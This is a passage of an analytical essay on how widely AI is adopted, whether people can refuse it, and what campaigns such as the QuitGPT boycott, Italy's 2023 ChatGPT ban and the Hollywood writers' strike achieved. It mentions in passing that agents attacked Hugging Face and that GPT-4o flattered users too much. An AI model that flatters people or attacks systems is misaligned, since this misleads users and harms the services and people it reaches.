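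Much of the gap depends on whether a survey counts firms or workers. The Census Bureau counts each firm once, and 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, though together they employ only about 27% of workers. If a town has nine two-person shops that don't use AI and one 182-person factory that does, only 10% of its firms use AI, but 91% of its workers have an employer that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) shows that weighting each firm in the Census survey by its number of employees raises the share that used AI last winter from 18% to 32%. Even the higher figure doesn't measure how many of those employees used AI themselves.

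Reported adoption also depends on the wording of the survey question. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks, so a factory that used a chatbot only for paperwork could truthfully answer no. The bureau now asks about use in "any of its business functions", and reported use in manufacturing more than doubled when it made the change.

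Some surveys also attract unusual respondents. Allen suggests that senior executives may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI. In August 2026, 86% of small businesses in a Goldman Sachs survey said they used it, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), but all of them had taken part in the bank's training programme for entrepreneurs. The US Chamber of Commerce's figure is 66%, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* finds that roughly a fifth of the smallest firms in the Census data used AI that month.

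The surveys even conflict on whether AI use at work is rising or falling. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* cites one in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% to 37% between June and September 2025. In another, which Allen uses, work use grew faster that autumn than in any earlier quarter since the survey began in 2024.

Surveys of individuals are somewhat easier to compare. In a Pew Research Center survey in February 2026, 49% of American adults said they used chatbots, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues describe the survey in *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) finds that 51% of Americans aged 14 to 29 use AI at least weekly.

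The table shows what each figure measures. It includes the 2026 edition of McKinsey's survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, in which Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) asked about agents.

| Source | Who answered, and when | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | American firms, May 2026 | AI in any business function | 19.8% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | American firms weighted by employees, November 2025 to January 2026 | AI in any business function | 32% |
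| Allen | American workers, November 2025 | Generative AI at work | 41% |
| Allen | American executives, weighted by employees, November 2025 | Any AI in the firm | 78% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion, May to June 2026 | Scaling up AI agents | 40% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | American adults, February 2026 | Any use of a chatbot | 49% |
| Gallup | Americans aged 14 to 29, February to March 2026 | AI in daily life, at least weekly | 51% |

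The figure on agents may be the most useful for judging danger, because an agent can do things its user didn't intend. It was 27% a year earlier, and among smaller organisations it stayed at 22%.

A count of users is a poor measure of danger. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a week counts as much as a programmer who runs agents all day. The count leaves out people whom a welfare office assesses with AI, and it would have left out the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It is also a poor guide to the revenue that pays for new models. Mediasat reports that Anthropic had about 40 million customers when it sold its shares, a small fraction of ChatGPT's users, but took in $17 billion last quarter, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion.

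### Whether users would rather refuse

Young Americans have kept using AI while becoming less hopeful about it. Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on a Gallup survey of 1,572 people, who used AI in their daily lives about as often as those surveyed in 2025. Over that year, the share who said AI made them hopeful fell by nine percentage points to 18%, the share it excited fell by 14 points to 22%, and the share it angered rose by nine points to 31%. Daily users became less hopeful too, but 38% of them were still hopeful, a far higher share than among other people their age.

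A lot of young Americans' anger about AI comes from people who already avoid it. Of those who never use it, 59% say it makes them angry, compared with 18% of daily users. Since daily users make up 22% of the age group, angry daily users are only about 4% of it. By the same calculation, about 16% are angry and use AI, but not daily. So roughly one young American in five both uses AI and is angry about it. That is an upper limit on the share who want to stop using AI but feel unable to, because a student can be angry about what AI is doing to illustrators and still be glad of its help with chemistry.

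Similarly, Pew found that about two thirds of American adults think AI is advancing too quickly, while only 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Four in ten expect it to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, but only 31% expect a negative effect on themselves. People who hold these views may want the government to slow AI down without wanting to use less of it themselves.

About half of adults don't use chatbots, and most of them seem content not to. Six in ten of these non-users say lack of interest is a major reason, and about seven in ten think they are unlikely to start within a year. Abstaining is probably easier for them than for the average worker, since non-use is most common among people over 65, who are less likely to have a boss or teacher asking them to use AI.

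Some customers want work done without AI. In a survey described in PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 23% of small businesses said they had gained customers who wanted a person to do the work, and 14% now get paid to fix AI's output. A firm can make money by offering human work if customers can tell who does it. That is much harder when the AI is hidden inside the firm's software.

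### Employers' mandates

Some employers leave their staff little choice. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, has called effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, fired engineers who didn't adopt it.

Both examples come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a similar demand at an unnamed software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer emailed the research and development staff and set a goal of using AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in pull requests (packages of code changes that a programmer submits for approval). The company didn't limit how much AI each programmer could use. The researchers examined the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after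 that person started using AI, and used developers whose AI use hadn't changed to estimate what would have happened anyway.

The company met its target in the tenth month. Average output rose from about 21 pull requests a month to 44, but little of that increase came when the email went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing with practice. The email seems to have mattered mainly by getting people to start, since most of them took up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, over the following months. Everyone received the email at the same time, so there is no way to know how many would have started without it.

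Of the 564 developers with enough data to analyse, 113 never used either of the two AI tools the company tracked. Not all of them necessarily refused to use AI, since some may have left the company before the tools arrived and others may have used different ones.

The mandate also put pressure on code reviewers. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company increasingly left this work to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. A reviewer who preferred to work without AI would have found it harder to keep up, even if nobody had ordered her to use it.

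A university computing course gives a cleaner estimate of how much expecting people to use AI increases its use. According to *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (2026), about two thirds of the students chose to use AI to improve their essays in both 2024 and 2025. In 2026 the teachers expected students to use it, and more than nine in ten did. So perhaps a quarter of the class used AI because of the new policy, and the other two thirds would have used it anyway. The 2026 students were a different group with better tools, but use hadn't grown between 2024 and 2025, so the policy is the most likely explanation for the increase.

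### AI that comes with something else

More Americans read AI summaries in their search results than use a chatbot. In Pew's survey, six in ten adults said they read these summaries, and another 10% weren't sure whether they had. If the unsure group did read them, they probably didn't choose to use AI.

Businesses also get AI with products they already have. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* reports that 54% of the AI users in Goldman Sachs' survey use features built into software such as QuickBooks, an accounting program, or Microsoft 365. OpenAI has begun to do something similar by adding "dots" to ChatGPT, which are agents that run all the time and act without waiting for a request. They are on by default for companies with an Enterprise contract, which pay nothing extra for them until 13 January 2027. Some of those companies may rely on them by then.

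Bundled AI is easier to avoid in some products than in others. In 2025 Apple let iPhone owners switch off its AI features in the phone's settings. Google offered no setting that permanently removed AI summaries from its search engine, though users could choose a "Web" filter after each search to see only links.

Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to household subscriptions for its office software in January 2025 and raised the price. That October, Australia's competition regulator sued the company, claiming it had led about 2.7 million customers to believe they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel, when they could have kept a cheaper plan without it. Customers learned of that plan only if they began to cancel. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds. Most of these customers probably didn't know they were free to refuse Copilot.

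Ignoring bundled AI does much less to limit its use than switching it off. When someone scrolls past a search summary, Google has already used the computing power to write it, so they only avoid its mistakes. The people who choose the default have far more influence than individual users do. Since dots are only on by default, one administrator can presumably turn them off for a whole company.

### Rivalry between firms

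Competition can push a firm into adopting AI even if nobody orders it to. Suppose two accounting firms share a market, and each is deciding whether to use AI. The table shows invented figures for their yearly profits, in millions of dollars.

| | Firm B refuses AI | Firm B adopts AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A refuses AI** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 5, B earns 14 |
| **Firm A adopts AI** | A earns 14, B earns 5 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

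If B refuses, A earns 14 by adopting and 10 by refusing. If B adopts, A earns 8 by adopting and 5 by refusing. Adopting is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both adopt and earn 8 each. They would each have earned 10 if neither had adopted. The first firm to adopt wins clients by lowering its prices, but once both have adopted, each has the same market share as before, charges less and has to pay for AI.

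Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An appeal to either firm's conscience would cost it 3 or 4 million a year. A rule that covered both could work better. If each firm that adopted AI had to pay more than 4 million, refusing would become the better choice whatever the other did. (They could also agree privately to refuse, but then each would gain by cheating, and competition law might forbid the agreement.)

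Whether real firms are in this position depends on how much an early adopter gains. PYMNTS reports that 57% of small businesses with growing revenue use AI frequently, compared with 29% of those with flat revenue. This may only mean that growing businesses have more money and energy to try new tools. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries, which the National Bureau of Economic Research published in February. Of these firms, 89% said AI had not affected their productivity over the previous three years. If they were right, a firm that had refused AI would have lost very little, and the 14 and the 5 in the table should both be close to 10.

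The table probably fits programming better than most other work. When a software company doubles its output, as one did in He and colleagues' study, its competitors have good reason to worry. In other fields, managers may adopt AI because they expect to fall behind without it, and that expectation can be enough to start the process even if it is mistaken.

The firms also might not prefer a world without AI. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 93% of AI users said it had been good for their business. Even when both accounting firms lose, their clients gain from the lower prices. So outsiders have no reason to want restraint just because the race hurts the firms. They do have a reason if adoption also harms them, as the theory of gradual disempowerment holds.

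### Collective traps

Individuals can get stuck in a similar way. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, describe a trap in which many people feel pressured to use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it didn't exist. They tested for this in an experiment that used real payments and involved more than 1,000 American college students.

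*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* measured how much money students would want for deactivating TikTok or Instagram while other students kept their accounts, and then how they valued a deactivation that would cover everyone, including them. In an early version of the results, described in a summary of the paper, users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if others stayed. But they would have paid $28 and $10 for everyone to leave.

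Compared with a world without TikTok, the average user is $28 worse off with an account. Quitting while everyone else stayed would leave them another $59 worse off, or $87 in total. For Instagram, the total is $57. It therefore makes sense for each student to keep their account, even though the average student would pay for TikTok to disappear. Compared with a world without the platform, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off.

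TikTok and Instagram also make people without accounts worse off. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, reports that these people would pay $67 to have others leave TikTok and $39 to have others leave Instagram.

Judged by the $59 alone, TikTok would have seemed good for its users. Caoui's estimate of how much people gain from chatbots could be misleading in the same way, because it is based on individual choices, which couldn't reveal a trap.

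There doesn't seem to be a comparable experiment on AI yet, but Gallup's figures give some reason to try one. Eight in ten young Americans think AI tools are likely to make it harder for them to learn in the future, but 52% of school students expect to need AI if they go on to college, up from 47% in 2025. A student who believes both may feel trapped, or may simply think that the time AI saves is worth some lost learning. Before signing a licence, a university could help tell these apart by asking how much money she would accept to give up ChatGPT for a term, first on her own and then along with her whole class.

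The result might well differ from the one for TikTok. Social media is more fun when friends use it too, and Bursztyn and colleagues found that users valued TikTok 33% more if their peers were on it. As people leave, the others have less reason to stay. But ChatGPT would write just as good an essay for a student whose classmates had all given it up, and the essay would stand out more. If students are trapped, it is probably by competition for grades and jobs, as with the two accounting firms. In that case, the first people to quit wouldn't make it easier for others to follow, and might make others more tempted to stay.

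### Evidence that people can still refuse

Most people who use AI are not willing to pay much for it. More than nine in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 73% of the businesses that used AI either relied on free tools or spent less than $100 a month. Large firms can be choosy as well. Microsoft said in January 2026 that businesses had bought 15 million seats for the work version of Copilot, about 3% of the more than 450 million seats they paid for in its office software. That share has probably risen since. By contrast, Microsoft simply added the household version to people's subscriptions.

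Cost also makes firms use less AI than they otherwise would. At the company that He and colleagues studied, average monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, reaching an annual rate of about $10,000. A company with a less generous policy might have limited spending long before that. According to FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026*, McKinsey's survey found that operating costs constrained AI use at several companies, although most of those surveyed planned to invest more.

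When a firm caps its spending on AI to save money, the developer loses as much revenue as it would from a boycott of the same size. But the developer can win the firm back with a discount, and both OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices in 2026. Cutting back because of cost therefore shows that a firm can manage with less AI, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to make AI safer.

Adoption also varies widely between countries and industries. In the survey that @IT describes, 78% of American firms used AI, compared with 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia, although all four countries are rich and their firms can buy much the same products. The Census Bureau found that 39.7% of American firms in the information sector (which includes software and publishing) used AI, as did 33.9% of those in finance and insurance. Both shares are far above the national figure. IDM's *Agent Use Follows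 Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations were scaling up agents in IT, but only 3% in manufacturing.

If competition forced every firm to adopt AI, such gaps should close quickly. So far they haven't, and AI use among American firms with fewer than 20 employees didn't change significantly between December 2025 and May 2026. Many of these firms may have no use for AI, which is different from resisting it. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that at Middlebury College in Vermont, where about 89% of male and 78% of female students use AI, the best predictor of whether a student uses it is the subject they study. The paper suggests that this is because AI helps more with some subjects than others. People whose work AI does badly can refuse it most easily, but they wouldn't have used it much anyway.

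## What AI boycotts and bans have achieved so far

ChatGPT is much easier to give up than AI that is built into office software or required by an employer. A subscriber can cancel in a few minutes, and several other chatbots can do much the same work. This makes ChatGPT a favourable case for testing what a customer boycott can achieve, and the QuitGPT campaign has tried one on a large scale.

### A boycott of one company

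The QuitGPT boycott began in early 2026 as a protest against a $25 million donation by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. The organisers first complained about the donation to friends, then made an Instagram post that got 20 million views. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose information safely, they said they want OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds. They also want the company to refuse to supply AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The boycott will continue until someone has verified that OpenAI has met these demands.

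None of this concerns how fast OpenAI builds new models or how it tests them. QuitGPT's organisers say they are "not an anti-AI movement", and a person who moves from ChatGPT to Claude does what they ask. The historian Rutger Bregman argues in The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT* that the great boycotts succeeded because anyone could buy a different brand of coffee or beer. The ease of switching may well explain why QuitGPT attracted so many people. But ChatGPT is easy to replace only because other companies offer something similar, so such a boycott mostly moves customers from one frontier developer to another.

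The campaign grew quickly after 27 February, when OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network just after the government punished Anthropic for insisting on limits.

### How many people left

QuitGPT claimed on 2 March that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, according to Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT': AI boycott surges after OpenAI-Pentagon military deal* (2026). The claimed total soon rose to 2.5 million, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, then to four million by June and 4.5 million in the interview with Psst.org. These totals include people who cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared a post about the boycott. Caswell reports that the campaign calculated its total from signatures, social media shares and app-use data.

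The organisers give a much lower estimate, just over 200,000, for the subscriptions they directly caused people to cancel. Psst.org didn't verify that number either. If it is right, fewer than one in twenty of the people in the total cancelled a subscription because of the campaign. OpenAI had more than 50 million individual subscribers on 27 February, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026), so it would have lost about 0.4% of them. At $20 a month, the cancelled subscriptions would have been worth $48 million a year, also about 0.4% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025.

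The organisers say the cancellations took $1.5 billion off OpenAI's market value. OpenAI's shares weren't on a stock exchange at the time, so nobody could have observed this drop. The figure is about 31 times the lost yearly revenue, and the organisers may simply have multiplied that revenue to get it.

Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates how people use apps, has better evidence. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimate that the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before. Those people could still have been a small share of ChatGPT's users. If 10,000 people had deleted the app on Friday, for example, 39,500 would have deleted it on Saturday, out of an audience of many millions.

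The usual figure, 9%, is also easy to misread. It is the average change in the number of deletions from one day to the next, but IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* calls it the app's "average daily churn", which would normally mean the share of users who leave each day. At that rate, ChatGPT would lose 94% of its users in a month.

The number of Americans using the app fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday. Some of this was probably an ordinary weekend dip, since the number was only 2% lower than in the previous week. Worldwide, daily use rose by 3% on the Monday. Deleting an app from a phone doesn't cancel a subscription, and some people who deleted it may have kept using the website.

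Claude gained a lot from the dispute. Its American downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, and on 2 March they passed ChatGPT's for the first time. Its daily users in the United States rose by about 27% over the three days to Sunday. But Lee notes that ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large. If that ratio held in the United States, Claude's new users would have equalled less than half a percent of ChatGPT's daily users there. Many of the new users may have come because Anthropic was in the news, without leaving ChatGPT.

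After that, the boycott had no visible effect on ChatGPT's growth. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February, almost a billion in July and more than 1.2 billion by December, when it also had twice as many paying customers as in February. OpenAI's revenue kept rising too. ChatGPT reached a billion users seven months after OpenAI's target of the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), but OpenAI had missed that target before QuitGPT began. The app analysts Apptopia estimate that ChatGPT's share of American chatbot app use had also already fallen, from 69% to 45% in the year to January 2026, mainly because Gemini and Grok were growing.

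The boycott might have slowed ChatGPT's growth slightly, but its user base had been growing by 2% to 3% a month from October to February. If American use was growing at that rate, ChatGPT would have made up a 2% loss in about three weeks.

### The Pentagon contract

QuitGPT more plausibly influenced OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. The original terms, quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), allowed use for all lawful purposes but ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explains that this left a gap, because the government can buy people's locations, browsing histories and financial details from data brokers.

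On Monday 2 March, OpenAI announced additional wording in its agreement with the Pentagon that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data it has bought. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement.

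OpenAI said the change was meant to make its principles as clear as possible. But Axios reports that it followed a "widespread backlash" and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had approached the Pentagon to rework the contract. Altman told his staff that the company shouldn't have rushed out the announcement, which "looked opportunistic and sloppy". *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) also describes OpenAI reopening an agreement that the company called "rushed".

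Public criticism very probably caused the change, but the boycott's contribution is much harder to judge because OpenAI was under pressure from several directions that weekend. Altman was answering critics' questions on X, and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits. QuitGPT's organisers give some of the credit to pressure from employees. OpenAI's managers could also see how many people were deleting the app, but nobody outside the company knows whether that worried them more than the pressure from their own staff.

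The new wording is a limited improvement. It closes the gap for purchased data, though the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" would let the Pentagon argue that it collected something by accident. It doesn't protect people outside the United States, and it adds no limit on autonomous weapons, which was another of QuitGPT's demands. The clauses OpenAI published also don't mention the NSA. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's muddled messages that week raised more doubts about its willingness to do what the government wanted.

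Outsiders can't check OpenAI's full contract with the Pentagon. In September, after a lawsuit, the Pentagon released papers that include a clause asking OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed that these papers were the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI says they were an early draft and that it rejected the clause. If OpenAI is right, it resisted a dangerous condition in early February, before most people had heard of the boycott.

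Meanwhile, OpenAI's military work expanded. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI* reports that OpenAI was preparing to put ChatGPT on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform as soon as July, for more than three million people. That is about 15 times the number of subscribers QuitGPT says it persuaded to leave.

On this evidence, QuitGPT did almost nothing to reduce how many people were exposed to AI, and there is no sign that it slowed development. OpenAI's training pauses later in the year followed incidents with its own models. The campaign may have helped make OpenAI's conduct a little safer in one contract within three days, long before lost subscriptions could have affected the company's budget.

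### Later calls to refuse AI

Students have taken the campaign to their universities. QuitGPT has organisers at Harvard, Stanford and several other American universities, and The New Arab reports that students have asked the group about starting petitions for their schools to divest from OpenAI. At the University of Edinburgh, one person collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth more than a million dollars a year. The number of signatures equals only about 1% of the number of students at Edinburgh, but the contract would bring OpenAI as much revenue as at least 4,000 individual subscriptions, so a successful petition could be an efficient use of a campaigner's time. The clearest result on a campus so far is the delay to students' access at the University of Colorado.

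Broader appeals then came from France in July, Gary Marcus in September and European video game unions in November. None seems to have produced a measured fall in AI use. The game unions may have the best prospects, since their members can refuse to work with AI as well as to buy it.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Governments can make many more people stop using an AI product at once. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT throughout the country. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding an age check for Italians and a form that Europeans could use to object to its training on their data. Because the block followed a regulator's order, the case is weak evidence of whether customers would have left by themselves, but it does show how people behave when a popular AI product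 suddenly disappears.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how Italy's ban affected programmers. They collected hourly records of work by more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in Italy and other European countries. They compared the change in Italians' output after the ban with the change in other Europeans' output over the same days, so that anything affecting all of Europe would cancel out. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

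Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Google searches and at the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. To estimate what would have happened without the ban, they compared Italy with a combination of other countries whose data had closely matched Italy's before it. Italians' interest in tools for getting around the block rose sharply. This suggests that many soon regained access to ChatGPT, although searching for such a tool doesn't prove that someone used it.

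A fall of half is surprisingly large for a product that was four months old, since not every programmer can have depended on it. Kreitmeir and Raschky's later analysis of more than 36,000 GitHub users found more mixed effects. Less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. The effects were short-lived in both analyses, and it remains unclear whether programmers lost much by going without ChatGPT.

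The ban protected few people for long, because determined users could get round it. But it changed OpenAI's conduct within four weeks, and people elsewhere in Europe could also use the form for objecting. OpenAI faced a legal order and the possibility that other European regulators would copy it, a much more serious threat than losing the same number of users to a boycott.

### Bans in schools and workplaces

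New York City's public schools, the largest school system in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks in January 2023 but reversed the policy in May. David Banks, who ran the schools, wrote that their initial fear had overlooked what AI could do for students and teachers, and that students would need to understand it in their future work. Several Australian states also banned ChatGPT in government schools that year, but education ministers then agreed on national guidelines for using it from 2024.

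The block in New York covered only the school network, so students could still use ChatGPT on their phones in the corridor or at home. It may have kept the chatbot out of some lessons, which helps if the goal is for children to practise writing. But it could do little about homework, the use that worried many teachers most. A school can prevent far more AI use by having pupils write essays by hand in the classroom than by blocking a website.

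Employers can control which tools their staff use at work, and some have banned generative AI. Samsung banned chatbots on company devices in 2023 after engineers pasted confidential code into ChatGPT. In a survey by the network equipment company Cisco, published in January 2024, 27% of organisations said they had banned generative AI at least temporarily.

Many workers ignore their employers' bans on AI tools. Salesforce, a software company, surveyed more than 14,000 workers in 14 countries in 2023. Of those who used generative AI at work, 40% said they had used a tool their employer had banned. In a survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries, which the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published in 2025, almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules.

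These numbers don't show that bans fail completely. Only 28% of the workers in Salesforce's survey used generative AI, so those who had used a banned tool made up about 11% of all respondents. A better survey would compare AI use among workers whose employers had banned it with use among similar workers whose employers had not. Salesforce also sells AI to businesses, so it has an interest in persuading managers to buy an approved tool instead of banning all of them.

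Secret use of AI can be riskier than permitted use. Workers with personal ChatGPT accounts and students on the free version lack the data protections in an institution's contract, and a manager who doesn't know that a worker used AI can't check the work.

### The Hollywood writers' strike

American film and television writers won firmer limits on AI by withholding their work. The Writers Guild of America began a 148-day strike against the major studios on 2 May 2023. Under the contract that ended the strike, a studio can't require a writer to use AI and must tell writers when material it gives them came from AI. AI can't count as the author of a script, so a studio can't have a chatbot write a first draft and then pay a person the lower rate for a rewrite. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees. The contract ran until May 2026, and the union and the studios have since renewed the limits.

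The studios bargained together, so the limits covered all of them. Unlike the two accounting firms in the earlier example, a studio that kept its human writers didn't have to worry that another big studio would replace its writers with AI. The writers could also enforce the terms, because they would often know if a studio had given them a script written by a chatbot.

The strike cost the writers almost five months' pay, and they could win it only because studios still needed them. If AI had been able to write a good television series, a strike might have encouraged the studios to use it instead. The contract doesn't bind AI companies, and it doesn't clearly stop studios from training AI on scripts they own, although the union kept the right to object. Nobody has measured how much AI use the contract prevented.

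American video game performers made similar gains after a strike that lasted from July 2024 until the summer of 2025. Game companies now need a performer's consent to create a digital copy of that performer and must disclose how they will use it.

### Features and advertisements that companies withdrew

Customers sometimes get a company to change an AI product without boycotting it. In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes frequent screenshots so that users can search for anything they have seen on their computer. Security researchers found that it stored the results in a form that a hacker could easily steal. After an outcry, Microsoft postponed the release, encrypted the data and left the feature off unless a user turned it on. Most people who could use Recall got it in April 2025, about ten months late. Recall is one of the best examples of objections making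 an AI product safer, though the researchers' evidence probably mattered at least as much as the number of people complaining.

Zoom also backed down in August 2023. Customers noticed that its terms seemed to let it train AI on their video calls, and within days it promised not to. Both companies could do what customers wanted without giving up much, and both sold to businesses that cared about confidentiality.

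Companies give up advertisements even more readily. During the 2024 Olympics, Google stopped showing one in which a father asks Gemini to write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete. In December 2025, McDonald's in the Netherlands withdrew a Christmas advertisement made with AI after people mocked it. Neither decision reduced the danger from AI, since Google kept promoting Gemini and McDonald's withdrew only one video.

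Duolingo, a language-learning app, is one of the few companies to say that such a backlash affected its growth. In April 2025 its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, announced that the company would be "AI-first" and would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Many users complained on social media. Daily users grew by 40% that spring, at the bottom of the company's forecast range, and von Ahn later blamed the backlash for growth not being higher. Duolingo's revenue still rose by 41%, and it kept using AI to make its courses.

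Customers don't always push for caution. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model that many users found warmer. So many of them objected that OpenAI restored it for subscribers within days. OpenAI had earlier had to correct GPT-4o for flattering people too much, and some of those who wanted it back had become emotionally attached to it.

### What boycotts achieve in other markets

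QuitGPT's results are fairly typical of boycotts. Brayden King, a sociologist at Northwestern University, studied boycotts of large American companies between 1990 and 2005. The typical boycott had little effect on sales, but roughly a quarter of those that attracted national press coverage won a concession. A company's share price fell by nearly 1% for each day of national newspaper coverage. King concluded that press attention predicts success better than the number of people who sign a petition or stop buying. He also found that companies were more likely to make concessions if their reputation was already declining.

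This fits OpenAI's behaviour in March 2026, when it reacted to bad publicity before any loss of income could have affected it. It also suggests that QuitGPT's inflated totals may have helped the campaign, since "1.5 million people" makes a better headline than "0.4% of subscribers". OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded then, but Anthropic's have been since November. If King's results still apply, a well-publicised boycott of Anthropic would now affect its shareholders within days.

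A few boycotts have reduced sales sharply. In April 2023 conservatives stopped buying Bud Light beer after the brand sent a personalised can to Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer. Marketing researchers Jura Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found that sales over the next three months were about 28% lower than in the same period of earlier years. The brewer put two marketing executives on leave and moved its advertising towards sport and country music.

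Several differences may explain why ChatGPT lost about 2% of its American users in a week while Bud Light lost over a quarter of its sales for months. Beer drinkers choose a brand each time they shop, whereas a ChatGPT subscription renews automatically. Friends can see which beer someone is holding but not which chatbot wrote their email. Many Bud Light customers also shared the boycotters' politics, and the brand, unlike ChatGPT, was not gaining millions of new customers elsewhere. The comparison suggests that visible uses of AI, such as illustrations in a shop or magazine, may be easier targets for a lasting boycott than private ones.

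Political boycotts can also prompt people to buy from a company whose position they support. The same three researchers found that after a 2020 boycott of the food company Goya, whose chief executive had praised Trump, its sales rose 22% as Trump's supporters bought more. The rise disappeared within three weeks. Claude's gains in March also came partly from people rewarding Anthropic for its stand, but Claude kept growing.

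Tesla's losses were larger, though they came from a general reaction to Elon Musk's politics as well as from organised protests. Economists at Yale compared sales in American counties with different shares of Democratic and Republican voters. They estimated that without Musk's political activities, Tesla would have sold 67% to 83% more cars in the United States between October 2022 and April 2025. Other makers of electric and hybrid cars sold 17% to 22% more than they otherwise would have, because many people who rejected a Tesla bought a similar car instead.

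Musk said in April 2025 that he would spend less time working for the government, on the day Tesla reported a 71% fall in quarterly profit. He left at the end of May. Falling sales may have hurried him, but his temporary post was due to end at about that time anyway. So even when a company loses a huge number of customers, it can be unclear why its leader changed course.

### Boycotts and the law

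If AI boycotts work mainly by attracting attention, their largest effects might come through politics. A law could cover every developer, which would solve the problem of customers moving from ChatGPT to Claude. QuitGPT's organisers say they also want to pressure regulators, and high school students in Minnesota are trying to set up clubs across the state so that policymakers can't ignore them. Marcus hopes for something similar from a wider boycott.

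There is little evidence yet that boycotts have influenced AI policy. No AI law seems to have passed because of a consumer boycott, and it would be hard to show that one did. The Democrats' gains in November's elections led investors to expect closer scrutiny of AI, but people worried about AI for many reasons besides QuitGPT, and they also voted on other issues. Better evidence would be a legislator who changed position and cited the boycott, or a bill that copied one of the boycott's demands soon after support for it surged.

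The writers' and actors' strikes come closer. Actors went on strike for 118 days in 2023, partly over studios making digital copies of them. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, then backed a California law, which the governor signed in September 2024. Under the law, a company can't enforce a contract term that lets it replace an actor's work with a digital copy if the term lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the actor had no lawyer or union representing them. This extended some of the strikers' gains to performers outside the union. The actors had an organisation that could help write a bill, argue for it in public and keep lobbying after the strike ended. A campaign to cancel ChatGPT can count cancellations on its website, but politicians have little reason to fear the people who cancel unless the campaign can turn them into voters or members.

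## Earlier technologies that buyers refused

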